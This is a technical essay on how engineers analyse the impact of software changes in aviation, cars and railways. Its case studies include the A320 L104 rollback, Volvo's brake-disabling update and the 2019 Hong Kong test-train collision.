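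The review team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, but that the rule did not adequately address how changes interact or add up. Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure were harsher in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which blamed the crashes on faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It argued that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed because an aircraft type could comply with the rules and still crash twice in five months.

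### The A320 upset and the recall of L104

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports, an independent website that republishes records of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The crew diverted to Tampa.

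The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which move control surfaces for pitch and roll. JetBlue identified one of them as the source of the fault and replaced it. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* quotes an early NTSB statement that the descent lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it and probably happened during a switch between ELACs.

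On 28 November Airbus warned airlines that one type of ELAC running software version L104 was vulnerable during solar flares. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. EASA required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair base. The fix was to return to the earlier version, L103+. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Its unnamed sources expected most to need only a simple update from the cockpit, but about 1,000 older ones to need new hardware.

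### Single event upsets

A single event upset occurs when a high-energy particle, such as a cosmic ray, strikes a chip and changes a stored 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The chip still works, but it holds a wrong number. For example, 5 in binary is 00000101. If a particle flips the second digit, the chip holds 01000101, which is 69.

Dewi Daniels, a software engineer who helped write DO-178C, explains that the main protection in aircraft is redundancy. For instance, three computers can perform the same calculation so that two correct results outvote a wrong one. Airliners also typically use memory that corrects its own errors, but this does not protect numbers inside the processor. Chips that resist radiation exist, but they are larger, heavier and slower, and use more power.

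Software can add another layer of protection. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes working on the landing gear software of the Airbus A380, which kept three copies of all critical data, one with every digit inverted. The table shows what happens if a particle hits the first copy of the number 5.

| Copy | Before the upset | After the upset | Number it represents |
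|---|---|---|---|
| First | 00000101 | 01000101 | 69 |
| Second | 00000101 | 00000101 | 5 |
| Third, inverted | 11111010 | 11111010 | 5 |

The program finds that the copies disagree and restores the 5. Programmers can also repeat calculations or regularly compute a checksum, a number used to check whether a block of memory has changed.

An update can easily leave a gap in this protection. If a programmer adds a critical value but stores only one copy, the program will still pass every ordinary test, because no particle disturbs the value during testing. Structural coverage would not reveal the omission either. Reviewers have to check how the program protects each new value, or testers have to corrupt the value deliberately and see what happens.

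### What is known about L104 and what is conjecture

Airbus has established that L104 was vulnerable, and going back to L103+ removes that vulnerability. What happened on the JetBlue flight is less certain. In its record, the NTSB describes the software's design only as "a possible contributing factor". Neither Airbus nor the investigators have said publicly which part of L104 was at fault.

Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that no other computer cross-checked, and that its software protection was insufficient, but he says this is a guess. He had made a similar guess a few days after the recall, in the email discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (Daniels, 2025). In the same discussion, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin reported that Thales, which makes the ELAC, had told Reuters it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question.

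The NTSB's investigation was still open in May 2026, and the NTSB, EASA and Airbus do not appear to have published a more detailed explanation since. Without one, it is impossible to say whether Airbus's impact analysis missed something, as Boeing's did. If Daniels is right, Airbus should have checked in that analysis whether the protections in L103+ also covered everything that L104 added.

### Going back to an earlier baseline

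Rolling back to an earlier baseline is attractive in an emergency because engineers do not need to know exactly which edit caused the problem. L103+ had already been approved, tested and used in service. Correcting L104 would have meant verifying new code while thousands of aircraft waited.

Engineers have to treat a rollback as a change and analyse its impact, though they may have little to re-verify. The evidence for the earlier version is valid only if everything around the software still matches the old baseline. If a manufacturer has since replaced a sensor, the earlier version may never have run with the new sensor. Engineers also have to prevent the withdrawn version from being installed again. EASA's directive prohibited airlines from installing L104 on aircraft that did not already have it.

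A rollback also removes whatever the newer version added or repaired. Daniels assumes that a later version will reintroduce L104's new functions with better protection. Similarly, the builder of the train with the neural network could restore the old weights and get exactly the old network back, including its poor performance in snow.

Boeing could not solve its problem by returning to the earlier 0.6-degree version of MCAS. The 737 MAX had never been in service with that version, and restoring the old limit would have brought back the unacceptable behaviour near a stall that had led Boeing to widen the function. Boeing therefore had to redesign MCAS while the aircraft stayed grounded.

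## Cars: ISO 26262, update approval and the Volvo brake recall

ISO 26262, the standard car makers follow for safety-related electronics and software, covers how engineers should analyse a software change. Many car makers can send new software to customers' cars wirelessly. In 2025 Volvo sent out a wireless update to repair a rear-view camera, and on some cars it also introduced a fault that could disable the brakes. European rules require car makers to get outside approval before releasing some updates, while the United States relies on recalls afterwards.

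### Where ISO 26262 requires an impact analysis

The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), adapts the general industrial standard IEC 61508 to road vehicles. In its vocabulary, a modification creates a new product from an existing one, such as a new car's braking system based on its predecessor's. A change alters a single product during its life, such as a correction to the brake software of cars already on the road. Part 2 requires an impact analysis for modifications, and Part 8 requires one for changes.

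Part 2 applies to both the "item", a whole system such as lane keeping, and the "element", a part of that system such as its camera or a program.

| Clause | When it applies | What engineers must identify |
|---|---|---|
| Part 2, 6.4.3 | A project starts from an existing item | Whether the item or its surroundings differ, how that affects safety, and which safety activities are necessary |
| Part 2, 6.4.4 | A project reuses an element | Whether its context differs, whether it still meets its safety requirements, which activities are necessary, and whether its documentation is sufficient |
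| Part 8, 8 | Someone requests a change | Which documents, code and tests the change affects, how it could affect safety, and who must be involved |

An item's surroundings can change even when the item is not modified. *Applied FuSa* (2025), a podcast for automotive safety engineers, gives two examples: moving a sensor to another place in the car and allowing a function designed for highways to work on rural roads. Engineers who reuse an element must also recheck the assumptions behind its earlier safety work, which Boeing failed to do when it expanded MCAS. If they conclude that the element needs no modification, they must still record the analysis as evidence for that conclusion.

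Under Part 8, a change goes through a request, an analysis, an evaluation and a documented implementation. Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project that develops basic software for cars, publishes the forms it uses for this. After tracing what a change affects, engineers use the project's *Impact Analysis Template* to describe how they will verify the affected items, estimate the effort and risk, and name the people involved, including the safety manager if the change affects safety. Under the project's *Change Management Work Products*, the record of a request must list everything that changed and the planned deployment date.

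A Part 2 analysis is partly meant to save work. A new development must meet all the requirements of ISO 26262, but a company that starts from an existing product can "tailor" the safety activities, omitting or reducing those that the analysis shows to be unnecessary. For example, if a steering program and its surroundings are unchanged, engineers may be able to keep its old safety analyses and some of its test results. A company can claim compliance without meeting a particular requirement only if tailoring has shown that the requirement does not apply, or if the company has written a justification for not meeting it and had that justification evaluated.

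Tailoring also applies to older products. The 2018 edition exempts systems that were on the market or in development before it was published, but a company that later alters a system already on the market by then must carry out the safety activities the alteration requires.

Since July 2024, ISO has listed Part 9, on analyses related to integrity levels, as due for revision. Part 8 has the same status. The 2018 edition is still the published one, and ISO has not announced a date for a third.

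### How the ASIL affects the work

Engineers assign an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) by considering what could happen if a function failed. They score three things:

- severity, from 1 for light injuries to 3 for life-threatening ones,
- exposure, from 1 to 4, for how often drivers are in a situation where the failure would be dangerous,
- controllability, from 1 to 3, where 3 means that few drivers could avoid the harm.

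The standard uses a table, but adding up the scores gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. A total loss of braking could score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is ASIL D. A missing rear-view image would normally score lower, because the driver can turn round and look.

Exposure refers to the driving situation, not the fault. If a fault disables the brakes only after an unusual sequence of events, engineers may not use that rarity to lower the ASIL, since drivers need their brakes on almost every journey.

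The procedure for handling a change is much the same at every ASIL, but the verification that engineers have to repeat is more rigorous at higher levels. For each kind of task, the standard lists methods and marks them as highly recommended, recommended or neither at each ASIL. In unit testing, for example, it highly recommends branch coverage (running both outcomes of every decision) from ASIL B upwards, and MC/DC only at ASIL D. A company may replace a listed method with another if it can justify the choice. This makes ISO 26262 more flexible than DO-178C, but it also means that two companies can run different tests after the same edit.

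### Software updates under UN Regulation 156

In Europe and many other places, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. This process, called type approval, relies on separate UN regulations for braking, steering and other systems. UN Regulation No. 156 (2021) covers the maker's later changes to the software. The European Union added it to the rules for approving whole vehicles because an update may affect how other approved systems work.

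According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, the regulation has applied in the EU since July 2022 to new vehicle types if the maker updates approved characteristics after registration, and since July 2024 to new types in general. Dates for vehicles of older types run from 2026 to 2029.

The maker must have a software update management system, which is a set of company procedures, not a program. An authority assesses the procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years unless the authority withdraws it. Among other things, the maker must be able to identify every software version, find out which other systems depend on the one it is updating, and check that the update is compatible with the last known hardware and software of each target car.

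For every update, the maker then has to assess and record the answers to these questions:

1. Does the update alter any of the values that define a type-approved system, or that the authority used when approving it?
2. Does it add, alter or switch on a function compared with the approved vehicle? If so, do the old test results still cover the vehicle?
3. Does it affect any other system that the vehicle needs for safe operation?

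If the update affects an approval, the maker applies to extend the approval or obtain a new one. Otherwise it can release the update without applying, but it must record what the update is for, which systems it may affect and that it passed verification. An error in the analysis can lead the maker to release an update that the authority should have reviewed, as can also happen when aircraft companies classify their own changes under EASA's rules.

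The regulation also introduced the RX software identification number (RXSWIN), which identifies the software that matters for approval under another UN regulation. The X stands for that regulation's number. Steering comes under Regulation 79, so UL, a testing company, gives the example of an identifier that starts with "RX79" and continues with the maker's own number for the steering software. An inspector can read the RXSWIN through the car's diagnostic port and look up the software versions that should be installed.

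The maker must issue a new RXSWIN only if a software change leads to an extended or new type approval. If engineers correct a fault in the steering software and conclude that the approval is unaffected, the car can keep its old RXSWIN, but the register for that RXSWIN must list the new version. An unchanged RXSWIN therefore means that the maker judged any software changes not to affect the approval.

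The original regulation let makers declare software versions to the authority instead of storing RXSWINs on the vehicle. A revision became binding on 4 June 2026, according to the UN's *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), an index of UN documents on vehicle rules, describes the revision as an update of the RXSWIN provisions. Under one interpretation, given in a working paper listed there, the revision requires an RXSWIN for each system approval that the maker assesses during an update, unless the maker plans no updates for that system. In May 2026 UN experts also discussed adding software identification to the braking and steering regulations.

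Regulation 156 defines software as digital data and instructions, and counts a change of configuration parameters as an update. New weights for a neural network would therefore fall under the regulation. The manufacturer would have to decide whether the old test results still applied to the vehicle, but the regulation does not explain how to decide this.

### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

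In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards but does not approve cars or later software updates before customers use them. If a car turns out to violate a standard or have a safety defect, the maker must report this to NHTSA and repair the car for free. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if the maker does not act.

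This can take years, as it did with Volvo's camera recall. On some cars the rear-view image could fail to appear when the driver reversed, which violated a federal standard on rear visibility. Volvo received its first report of the problem in April 2021. NHTSA raised it at a meeting in March 2025, and Volvo recalled 413,151 cars on 30 April to install new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-282* (2025).

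Volvo could release that software to American drivers without anyone outside the company having to accept an impact analysis first. A recall remedy is a change like any other, but owners have good reason to install it quickly because it is meant to make their cars safer.

### The Volvo brake fault

Plug-in hybrid and electric cars can slow down by regenerative braking, in which the motor acts as a generator and charges the battery. Volvo's hybrids have a "B" mode and its electric cars have a "One Pedal Drive" mode. In both, the car slows noticeably when the driver releases the accelerator. On a long descent, a driver using either mode may not need the brake pedal for some time, but the pedal must still work because it operates the hydraulic brakes.

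Volvo's first filing on the fault, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (NHTSA, 2025), traced it to version 3.5.14 of the brake control module's software, released on 25 April 2025. If drivers coasted downhill in one of these modes for at least 1 minute and 40 seconds without using the brake pedal, the car could lose all braking when they next pressed it. They received no warning. Volvo knew of three related accidents, none of which caused injuries.

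| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April | Volvo releases version 3.5.14 |
| 13 May | First report of the symptom reaches Volvo |
| 11 June | Volvo reproduces the fault in its own tests |
| 12 June | Volvo warns owners and files the recall |
| 16 June | Volvo offers corrected software, version 3.6.4 |
| 24 June | Volvo files an amended report |

The camera repair caused the fault, according to NHTSA's public warning in July. The camera filing mentions only camera module software, while the brake filing concerns the brake control module, so the update must have contained more than the camera correction. Volvo Car USA's *Recall R10329 BCM2 Software* (2025), a dealer bulletin, lists the affected software parts as "Total Upgrade" packages, which suggests Volvo distributed new software for many of the car's computers together.

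Airbus had responded to its elevator fault by going back to an earlier software version. Volvo instead released a new version five days after reproducing its brake fault, and told owners not to use the two driving modes in the meantime. Going back to an earlier version would presumably have restored the camera problem.

Wireless delivery spread both the fault and its repair quickly. About 1,000 cars still lacked the correction in mid-July, but by the end of April 2026 Volvo had dealt with 11,387 of the 11,469 affected US cars, or 99.3 percent (NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V392* (2026)). In December 2025 Volvo replaced the camera recall with a new one, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V908* (2025) states that cars repaired under the old recall also need the new remedy.

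Volvo also had trouble identifying which cars had the faulty software. Its first filing listed 14,014 cars but appears to count nearly 4,000 XC60s twice. Without the duplicates the total is 10,036, so the amended figure of 11,469 adds 1,433 cars, mostly XC60s and XC90s. Volvo probably missed these at first because it could not identify every affected car by its production date. According to the dealer bulletin, cars from model years 2020 to 2024 were affected only if a workshop had replaced their brake control module. To find them, Volvo needed an up-to-date record of the hardware in each car, which Regulation 156 requires makers to consult before they send an update.

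### Which links and tests could have revealed the fault

Engineers who followed trace links only from the camera problem would probably not have reached the brakes. Comparing the whole update with the baseline would have shown that the brake software had also changed. That change needed its own impact analysis at the brakes' ASIL.

The edited brake code should link to a requirement that the driver can always brake. Volvo's amended filing to NHTSA states that hydraulic braking "should be available at any time". The link from that requirement to its tests is less reassuring, because a test can check the brakes only at particular times and in particular conditions. The table shows what tests of the faulty version would have found under the conditions Volvo described.

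| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Normal mode, coast downhill for 2 minutes, press the brake | Brakes work |
| B mode, coast downhill for 10 seconds, press the brake | Brakes work |
| B mode, drive downhill for 2 minutes, press the brake every 20 seconds | Brakes work |
| B mode, coast downhill for 2 minutes, press the brake | Brakes may fail |

All four tests could be linked to the same requirement. An engineer who had only the first three would find no gap in the trace table and no problem when rerunning them after the edit.

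Eclipse S-CORE's *Process Requirements* tell engineers to follow the links between requirements, design and code step by step, but not the links to tests. They rely on the automated test system to detect the effects of a code change through failed tests. This approach misses any effect that no existing test can detect.

Measuring structural coverage might not have helped either. Suppose a program counts milliseconds in a 16-bit variable. The variable can hold 65,536 values, so it returns to zero after about 66 seconds, and the program may then behave as if the descent had just begun. A one-second test can execute every statement and decision in that program without revealing the problem. Nothing in the filings indicates that Volvo's fault was of this kind, but the example shows why elapsed time needs separate tests.

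The slope may have mattered only because it let the car coast for long enough. On a level road, a car in B mode would normally stop long before 100 seconds had passed. If so, the fault would depend only on the mode and the time since the driver last used the pedal. Six tests would cover two modes with coasts of 10, 60 and 120 seconds, and would take 6 minutes and 20 seconds of coasting. The hard part is thinking to include 120 seconds, because all the tests would pass if the longest coast were 60 seconds. If the software also used the slope as an input, the engineers would have to vary that too.

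Testing this on a road requires a long descent, since a car at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 kilometres in 100 seconds. A simulator connected to the real brake control module can repeat the descent overnight at different speeds and battery levels. Long descents are also worth testing because a full battery cannot absorb much more energy, so regenerative braking weakens and the hydraulic brakes have to take over.

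### What the filings leave unknown

On its form, NHTSA asks the maker to describe a defect and its cause, but not how the defect got through verification. In its amended filing, Volvo attributes the fault to an incorrect software modification that prevented brake pressure from building up. It does not describe the modification or its purpose, or explain why the camera remedy included new brake software. Neither filing gives the ASIL of the brake software or mentions an impact analysis, so readers cannot tell whether engineers failed to identify the affected tests, or identified them and found that they passed.

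The filings also differ on some details. The minimum coasting time is 1 minute and 40 seconds in the first and 1 minute and 30 seconds in the second. The first lists Volvo as the component's manufacturer, while the second lists Continental, a German supplier. These entries do not establish which company made the faulty edit. ISO 26262 requires a car maker and its suppliers to agree on who is responsible for which safety activities. The effects of a change can still go untested if each company assumes that the other will test them. Whether that happened here is not public.

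## Railways: EN 50716 and the 2019 Hong Kong test collision

A software change on a European main-line railway can fall under two sets of rules. EN 50716 is a standard for the work on the software itself, while EU Regulation 402/2013 covers the decision to change the railway. Both are meant to prevent accidents like the one in Hong Kong in March 2019, when two metro trains collided during a night test of new signalling software, although neither applied there. Programmers had introduced the error that led to the collision 20 months earlier, while correcting something else.

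### Integrity levels and independent roles in EN 50716

CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, published EN 50716, *Railway Applications*, in November 2023. It replaces EN 50128, which covered signalling software, and EN 50657, which covered software on board trains. National standards bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards. Software developed under the older standards can still count as compliant when a new project reuses it.

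The standard has five integrity levels, with Basic Integrity below SIL 1 to SIL 4. SIL 1 and SIL 2 require the same techniques, as do SIL 3 and SIL 4. If a change moves a function from SIL 1 to SIL 2, the old evidence may therefore still be sufficient, but a move from SIL 2 to SIL 3 can require techniques that nobody used the first time.

Three roles matter when software changes. A verifier checks the output of each development stage. A validator judges whether the finished software meets its requirements and suits its intended use, and must authorise its release. From SIL 1 upwards, an assessor from outside the project team makes a separate judgement. The assessor may work for the supplier, but only in a part of it that is independent of the project.

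Clause 6.6 requires an impact analysis for changes to software that is in use or still under development. The analysis must state which re-verification, re-validation and re-assessment the change needs, and someone must authorise the change before programmers make it. The engineers then return to the appropriate stage of development and repeat all the stages after it. On the train door controller, they could return to the coding stage to correct a coding error in the speed filter, but they would have to return to the requirements to make the doors lock at a lower speed.

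If engineers make several changes, they must also consider the cumulative impact, which may require a complete retest. The door controller's five functions originally took 45 of the 50 milliseconds available in each cycle. Suppose two teams each make a change that adds 3 milliseconds. Each team compares its own change with the baseline, calculates a total of 48 milliseconds and finds no problem. Together the changes bring the total to 51 milliseconds, so the controller can't finish its work within the cycle.

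### Minor changes still need an analysis

EN 50716 does not apply retrospectively. An existing system has to meet the whole standard only if it undergoes a major modification. Only clause 9.2, on maintenance, applies to minor changes.

Under EN 50716, the supplier must decide whether a change is major or minor before starting work on it, and submit the decision to the validator with a written justification. From SIL 1 upwards, the assessor must also evaluate the decision and record the result. The standard's list of definitions doesn't include "major" or "minor". EASA gives aircraft companies a firmer starting point with its rule that code changes at levels A and B are normally major. The railway standard relies more on the validator and assessor to check the supplier's judgement.

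Clause 9.2 is still demanding. For every change, the supplier must record

- the request and the nature of any fault,
- the effects on the whole system, including hardware, people and the environment,
- exactly what the programmers changed,
- the revalidation, regression testing and re-assessment.

The people who maintain the software need at least the same expertise, tools and documentation as those who developed it. This can be difficult to arrange for a train that stays in service for decades.

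The standard describes three possible scopes for revalidation. The table applies them to a change in the door controller's speed filter, F2.

| Scope | Existing tests to rerun |
|---|---|
| Only the changed components | None, since F2 has no tests of its own |
| All identified affected components | 7, for locking the doors and showing the speed |
| The complete system | 10, including the event log |

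Only the last option would have revealed the lost log events in the earlier example. The middle option covers only the affected components that engineers have identified, so any that the impact analysis missed go untested. EN 50716 requires the validation plan to address the scope according to the integrity level, but clause 9.2 does not assign a scope to each level.

The standard also has rules for installing a new version. The supplier must have a procedure for returning to the previous release, as Airbus did with the A320, and must be able to trace which installations have which software. Volvo struggled to do this when it had to find the cars with faulty brake software.

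### Items that engineers cannot trace

EN 50716 requires traceability between requirements, design, code and tests. For older software or a prototype, engineers may establish the links after the code exists, provided they do so before verification and validation.

Clause 6.5.4.17 requires engineers to demonstrate that any item they cannot adequately trace has no bearing on the safety or integrity of the system. They may be able to do this for a leftover diagnostic routine by showing that nothing calls it.

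Engineers could not trace each weight of a neural network that checks whether a train doorway is clear. No single weight corresponds to a requirement, though together the weights determine whether the doors may close on a passenger. Leaving aside EN 50716's separate provisions on machine learning, engineers could try to trace the whole weights file as one item, linking it to the requirement to detect people in the doorway and to all ten thousand test images. But any retraining changes the file, so even with complete links, every retraining would put all ten thousand images back in the impact set, and the tracing would save no work.

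### When a change to the railway is "significant"

Regulation 402/2013 applies to technical, operational and organisational changes on main-line railways, which can include a new signalling system, a different operating rule or a reorganised maintenance department. The UK kept a slightly amended version after leaving the EU, and its rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, explains it in *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024).

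The organisation that wants to make the change is called the proposer. It is usually a train operator or the company that manages the track, but it can be a manufacturer. It first decides whether the change affects safety. If so, it uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is significant, based on six criteria in Article 4 of the regulation:

- **Failure consequence:** the credible worst case if the changed system fails, taking into account safety barriers outside it.
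- **Novelty:** whether the change is new to the railway industry or to the organisation making it.
- **Complexity:** how complicated the change is.
- **Monitoring:** whether the proposer can monitor the changed system throughout its life and intervene.
- **Reversibility:** whether the proposer can go back to the old system.
- **Additionality:** what the change adds up to when combined with recent safety-related changes that were not judged significant.

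The last criterion, which resembles EN 50716's rule on cumulative impact, makes it harder to split a large change into small ones that each escape scrutiny.

For a significant change, the proposer must identify the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable by following an established code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. An independent assessment body then evaluates how the proposer managed the risks. This body can be a department of the same company if it meets the regulation's criteria. EN 50716's assessor, by contrast, judges only the software.

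If the proposer decides that a change is not significant, it must record its reasons but does not need an assessment body. The Office of Rail and Road strongly recommends following the same process anyway, and other safety laws still require a risk assessment. Even so, the proposer has a motive to classify a change as not significant, because doing so avoids the cost and delay of an independent assessment.

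The British guidance gives replacing fixed trackside signals with in-cab signalling as an example of a significant change. Hong Kong's project was on a similar scale, but the British rules would not have covered it even in London, because they exempt metros.

### Three controllers for one stretch of track

In 2015 MTR, which runs Hong Kong's metro, hired a joint venture of the French companies Alstom and Thales to replace the signalling on seven lines. The old system divides the track into fixed sections and allows only one train in each at a time. With the new one, trains report their position and speed by radio, and a computer called a zone controller works out how far each train can safely go. This lets trains run closer together.

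The zone controller also has to keep trains apart at crossovers, the short tracks that connect one main track to the other. It uses "conflict zone data" to identify the places where routes cross and the trains using them. If one train has a route through a conflict zone, the controller must not give another train a conflicting route.

Signalling systems of this kind usually have two controllers. MTR asked for a third so that trains could keep running if both failed.

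| Controller | Role | Data it holds |
|---|---|---|
| A, primary | Controls the trains | Full, current data |
| B, hot standby | Takes over if A fails | Same as A, constantly synchronised |
| C, warm standby | Takes over if A and B both fail | Only part of A's or B's data |

C received only part of the data, as a guard against common mode failure, in which one cause disables every copy of a system. Corrupted data that stopped A could also stop B, which held the same data. C was meant to survive by rebuilding the riskier data itself. It was also in a different station and had its own power supply.

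All three controllers had the same hardware and software. A plug fitted to each one determined whether it acted as A, B or C.

### The change of July 2017

In June 2017 the supplier discovered that the software departed from this design by copying all the data to C. The next month its programmers changed the software to leave out six kinds of data, including the conflict zone data. When C took over, it was supposed to rebuild the conflict zone data. Trackside equipment would supply live information, such as how many trains were using a zone, and C's own database would supply fixed information, such as the zone's identity and the number of routes through it.

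MTR's investigation panel found three errors in this change. Its report is attached to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's briefing paper *2019年3月18日港鐵荃灣綫新信號系統測試事故* (2019).

1. The supplier's development documents did not mention that the software would stop copying conflict zone data to C.
2. A coding error prevented C from rebuilding the data properly.
3. The software allowed C to take control even though the data was missing.

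Hong Kong's railway safety regulator, the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), reached the same conclusion in the government's inquiry. Its *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019) explains that the subroutine for combining the live and fixed information did not run when C took over, so C's calculations did not treat the crossover at Central station as a conflict zone.

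The documents did list some of the data that C would no longer receive, namely route requests, route authorisations and the limits of how far each train could go. A reviewer could easily have taken this list to be complete. Boeing had at least recorded its MCAS change in the requirements, but here programmers changed safety-critical behaviour without fully recording the change there, so engineers who followed the trace links could not find it.

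A check on C's data before it took over would have made the coding error much less dangerous, because the check could have kept C from taking control. The trains would then have stayed where they were, which an aircraft in flight cannot do.

### The collision

On 18 March 2019, MTR ran 34 trains without passengers to practise what to do if A and B both failed. At about 2:34 a.m., staff switched off A and then B. C took over and all the trains stopped, as intended. Staff in the control centre then began to restart them one at a time.

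C set a route over the crossover for a train leaving Central. Before that train moved, a member of staff cancelled the fixed order in which trains used the platforms, so that a waiting train could enter an empty platform. About eight seconds later, C gave the waiting train a conflicting route over the same crossover. Both trains set off automatically. The arriving train hit the departing one at 19 km/h, while the departing train was travelling at 31 km/h. The arriving train's driver had pressed the emergency stop button, but too late. Both drivers went to hospital, one with a slight knee injury. The line between Admiralty and Central stayed closed for two days.

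MTR originally planned the exercise with four trains. Its panel pointed out that two would have been enough for a collision, and that using 34 only made the hidden fault more likely to appear.

### The simulation that the supplier did not run

EMSD found no record of a full simulation of conflicting routes with A and B failed and C in control. The supplier had not done one in the tests at the factory or on the line. IEEE 1474.4, an international recommendation for this type of signalling, calls for as much simulation as possible before the equipment leaves the factory.

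The supplier had tested the switchover to C and had tested the common software in many other simulations, but it did not repeat those simulations on C, because C ran the same software. That would have been reasonable while C also received the same data. After July 2017, C had to rebuild some of its data, so passing a test on A no longer showed that C would behave correctly. Rothermel and Harrold's condition of controlled regression testing is meant to exclude this problem.

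The missing test was feasible. According to the Hong Kong Free Press (2019), MTR's managing director said the suppliers re-enacted the crash in their Toronto laboratory the day it happened and noticed the problem. EMSD and its advisers later reproduced the collision in simulators at three sites, using the same software version.

Measuring structural coverage could also have helped, because the subroutine never ran when C took over. But engineers would have needed to measure C separately, since combined results from all three controllers would have hidden the gap if the subroutine had run on A or B.

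Successful tests on the line made the system look safer than it was. In October 2018 the supplier's safety documents removed the limit on the number of trains that could run when C took over. In January 2019 MTR and the supplier tested the whole line with 30 trains and C on standby. The fault could have appeared in a test only if C took control and two trains then needed conflicting routes. Roderick Smith, a railway safety expert who advised the government, cautioned that simulations cover only the situations their designers imagine, and that testing everything complex software might do is difficult or even impossible.

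Smith is right about testing in general, but this situation was not hard to imagine. Preventing conflicting routes is one of a zone controller's basic safety functions, and a controller that takes over from two others should be tested on all of those functions. EMSD similarly thought that, because C was a new design, the supplier should have simulated it as fully as possible, not just as the development documents described. Testers who work only from the documents are likely to miss whatever the documents leave out.

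Felix Schmid, a signalling specialist who also advised the government, thought the people involved did not realise how critical it was to combine two major changes, installing this type of signalling on a working railway and adding C. EN 50716's clause on cumulative impact and Regulation 402/2013's additionality criterion address the same kind of risk, although they are mainly useful for changes that look small individually.

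The collision is weak evidence against the railway standards, because the supplier had not followed them. The contract required compliance with EN 50128, then in force, and with EN 50129, which covers the safety of signalling electronics. TPD System Asia, a consultancy working for the government, concluded that the supplier's requirements management, safety management and software development did not meet these standards.

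### Who was responsible

MTR's panel attributed the collision to the supplier's three errors. Two of MTR's own directors chaired the panel, which also included outside experts. The experts from WSP, an engineering consultancy, said they too would have allowed the exercise, given the safety documents Thales had issued.

The Hong Kong Government accepted the panel's explanation of the cause but objected that its report did not discuss how MTR's project team had supervised the work. In *EMSD announces investigation results on incident of new signalling system testing*, the government told MTR to avoid "over-reliance on the contractor".

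An independent safety assessor hired by MTR warned the company in October 2018 that weaknesses in the supplier's safety assurance could lead to an accident. In February 2019, and again 13 days before the collision, the assessor expressed doubt that the system fully met international standards. The supplier kept finding potential safety problems in core software that already had a safety certificate, which the assessor took as a sign of a weak development process.

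MTR responded by postponing the system's opening by six months but continued the exercises. The assessor's job was to judge whether the system was ready for passengers, not whether it was safe to run test trains. The assessor also told MTR's panel that none of the findings gave a specific reason to stop testing.

MTR's panel treated this as support for going ahead, but it is not very reassuring. An assessor who doubts a development process usually cannot say where the errors are, because the process has failed to find them. MTR could have kept testing with fewer trains, or with trains kept well apart, until the supplier had answered the assessor's concerns. Poor communication made matters worse. TPD System Asia found that people had mistaken a PowerPoint presentation for permission to carry out the exercise.

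Thales initially disputed that its software was at fault. According to Asia Times (2019), Thales vice-president Amaury Jourdan told local newspapers that there was "nothing wrong" with the software's design. He said the problem was related to the Hong Kong system's "redundancy architecture", meaning its arrangement of backup controllers. Sum and Yau, in *Hong Kong MTR bosses could punish supplier of signalling system*, also reported that a top designer denied a software fault had caused the crash.

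Jourdan's argument about the architecture had some merit. The third controller was unusual, MTR had asked for it, and TPD System Asia thought nobody had clearly explained why it was needed. But the supplier had agreed to build it and was responsible for making it safe, and both investigations found errors in the supplier's code. The supplier later replaced the software team responsible for the errors and agreed to bring in an outside software assessor.

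MTR originally planned to open the new system in May 2018. After the collision, the supplier proposed changes to the software, and MTR postponed the opening to 2025 at the earliest because of the time and complexity involved (RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system may come in 2025* (2022)). In February 2026, MTR announced that the system would start on 15 March. By then, each train had completed at least 200 kilometres of test runs over 18 months, including simulations of peak-hour service (RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system to go live Mar 15* (2026)).

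## Partitions and safety monitors that limit the reach of a change

The engineers in Hong Kong separated controller C from the other two so that corrupted data could not disable all three. Separation can also reduce the work that follows a change. If one part of a system can affect another only through a known connection, engineers who change the first part but not the connection have grounds for keeping the evidence for the second. Aircraft makers use this approach when several programs share a computer. When a component such as a neural network is too complex to verify fully, engineers can add a simple safety monitor meant to keep the system safe whatever the component does.

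### Fixed shares of time and memory

On older aircraft, each function, such as the autopilot or flight management, has its own computer. This isolates faults but duplicates a lot of hardware. Integrated modular avionics (IMA) puts several functions on a shared computer. According to the FAA's draft advisory circular *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, the applicant's main safety task is to show that the functions are as isolated from each other as they would be on separate computers.

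Partitioning provides most of this isolation. The hardware blocks any program from writing outside its own area of memory. The operating system gives each program a fixed time window in a repeating schedule and interrupts the program when the window ends. The FAA calls partitioning "robust" if it holds in all circumstances, including hardware failures and design errors in the programs.

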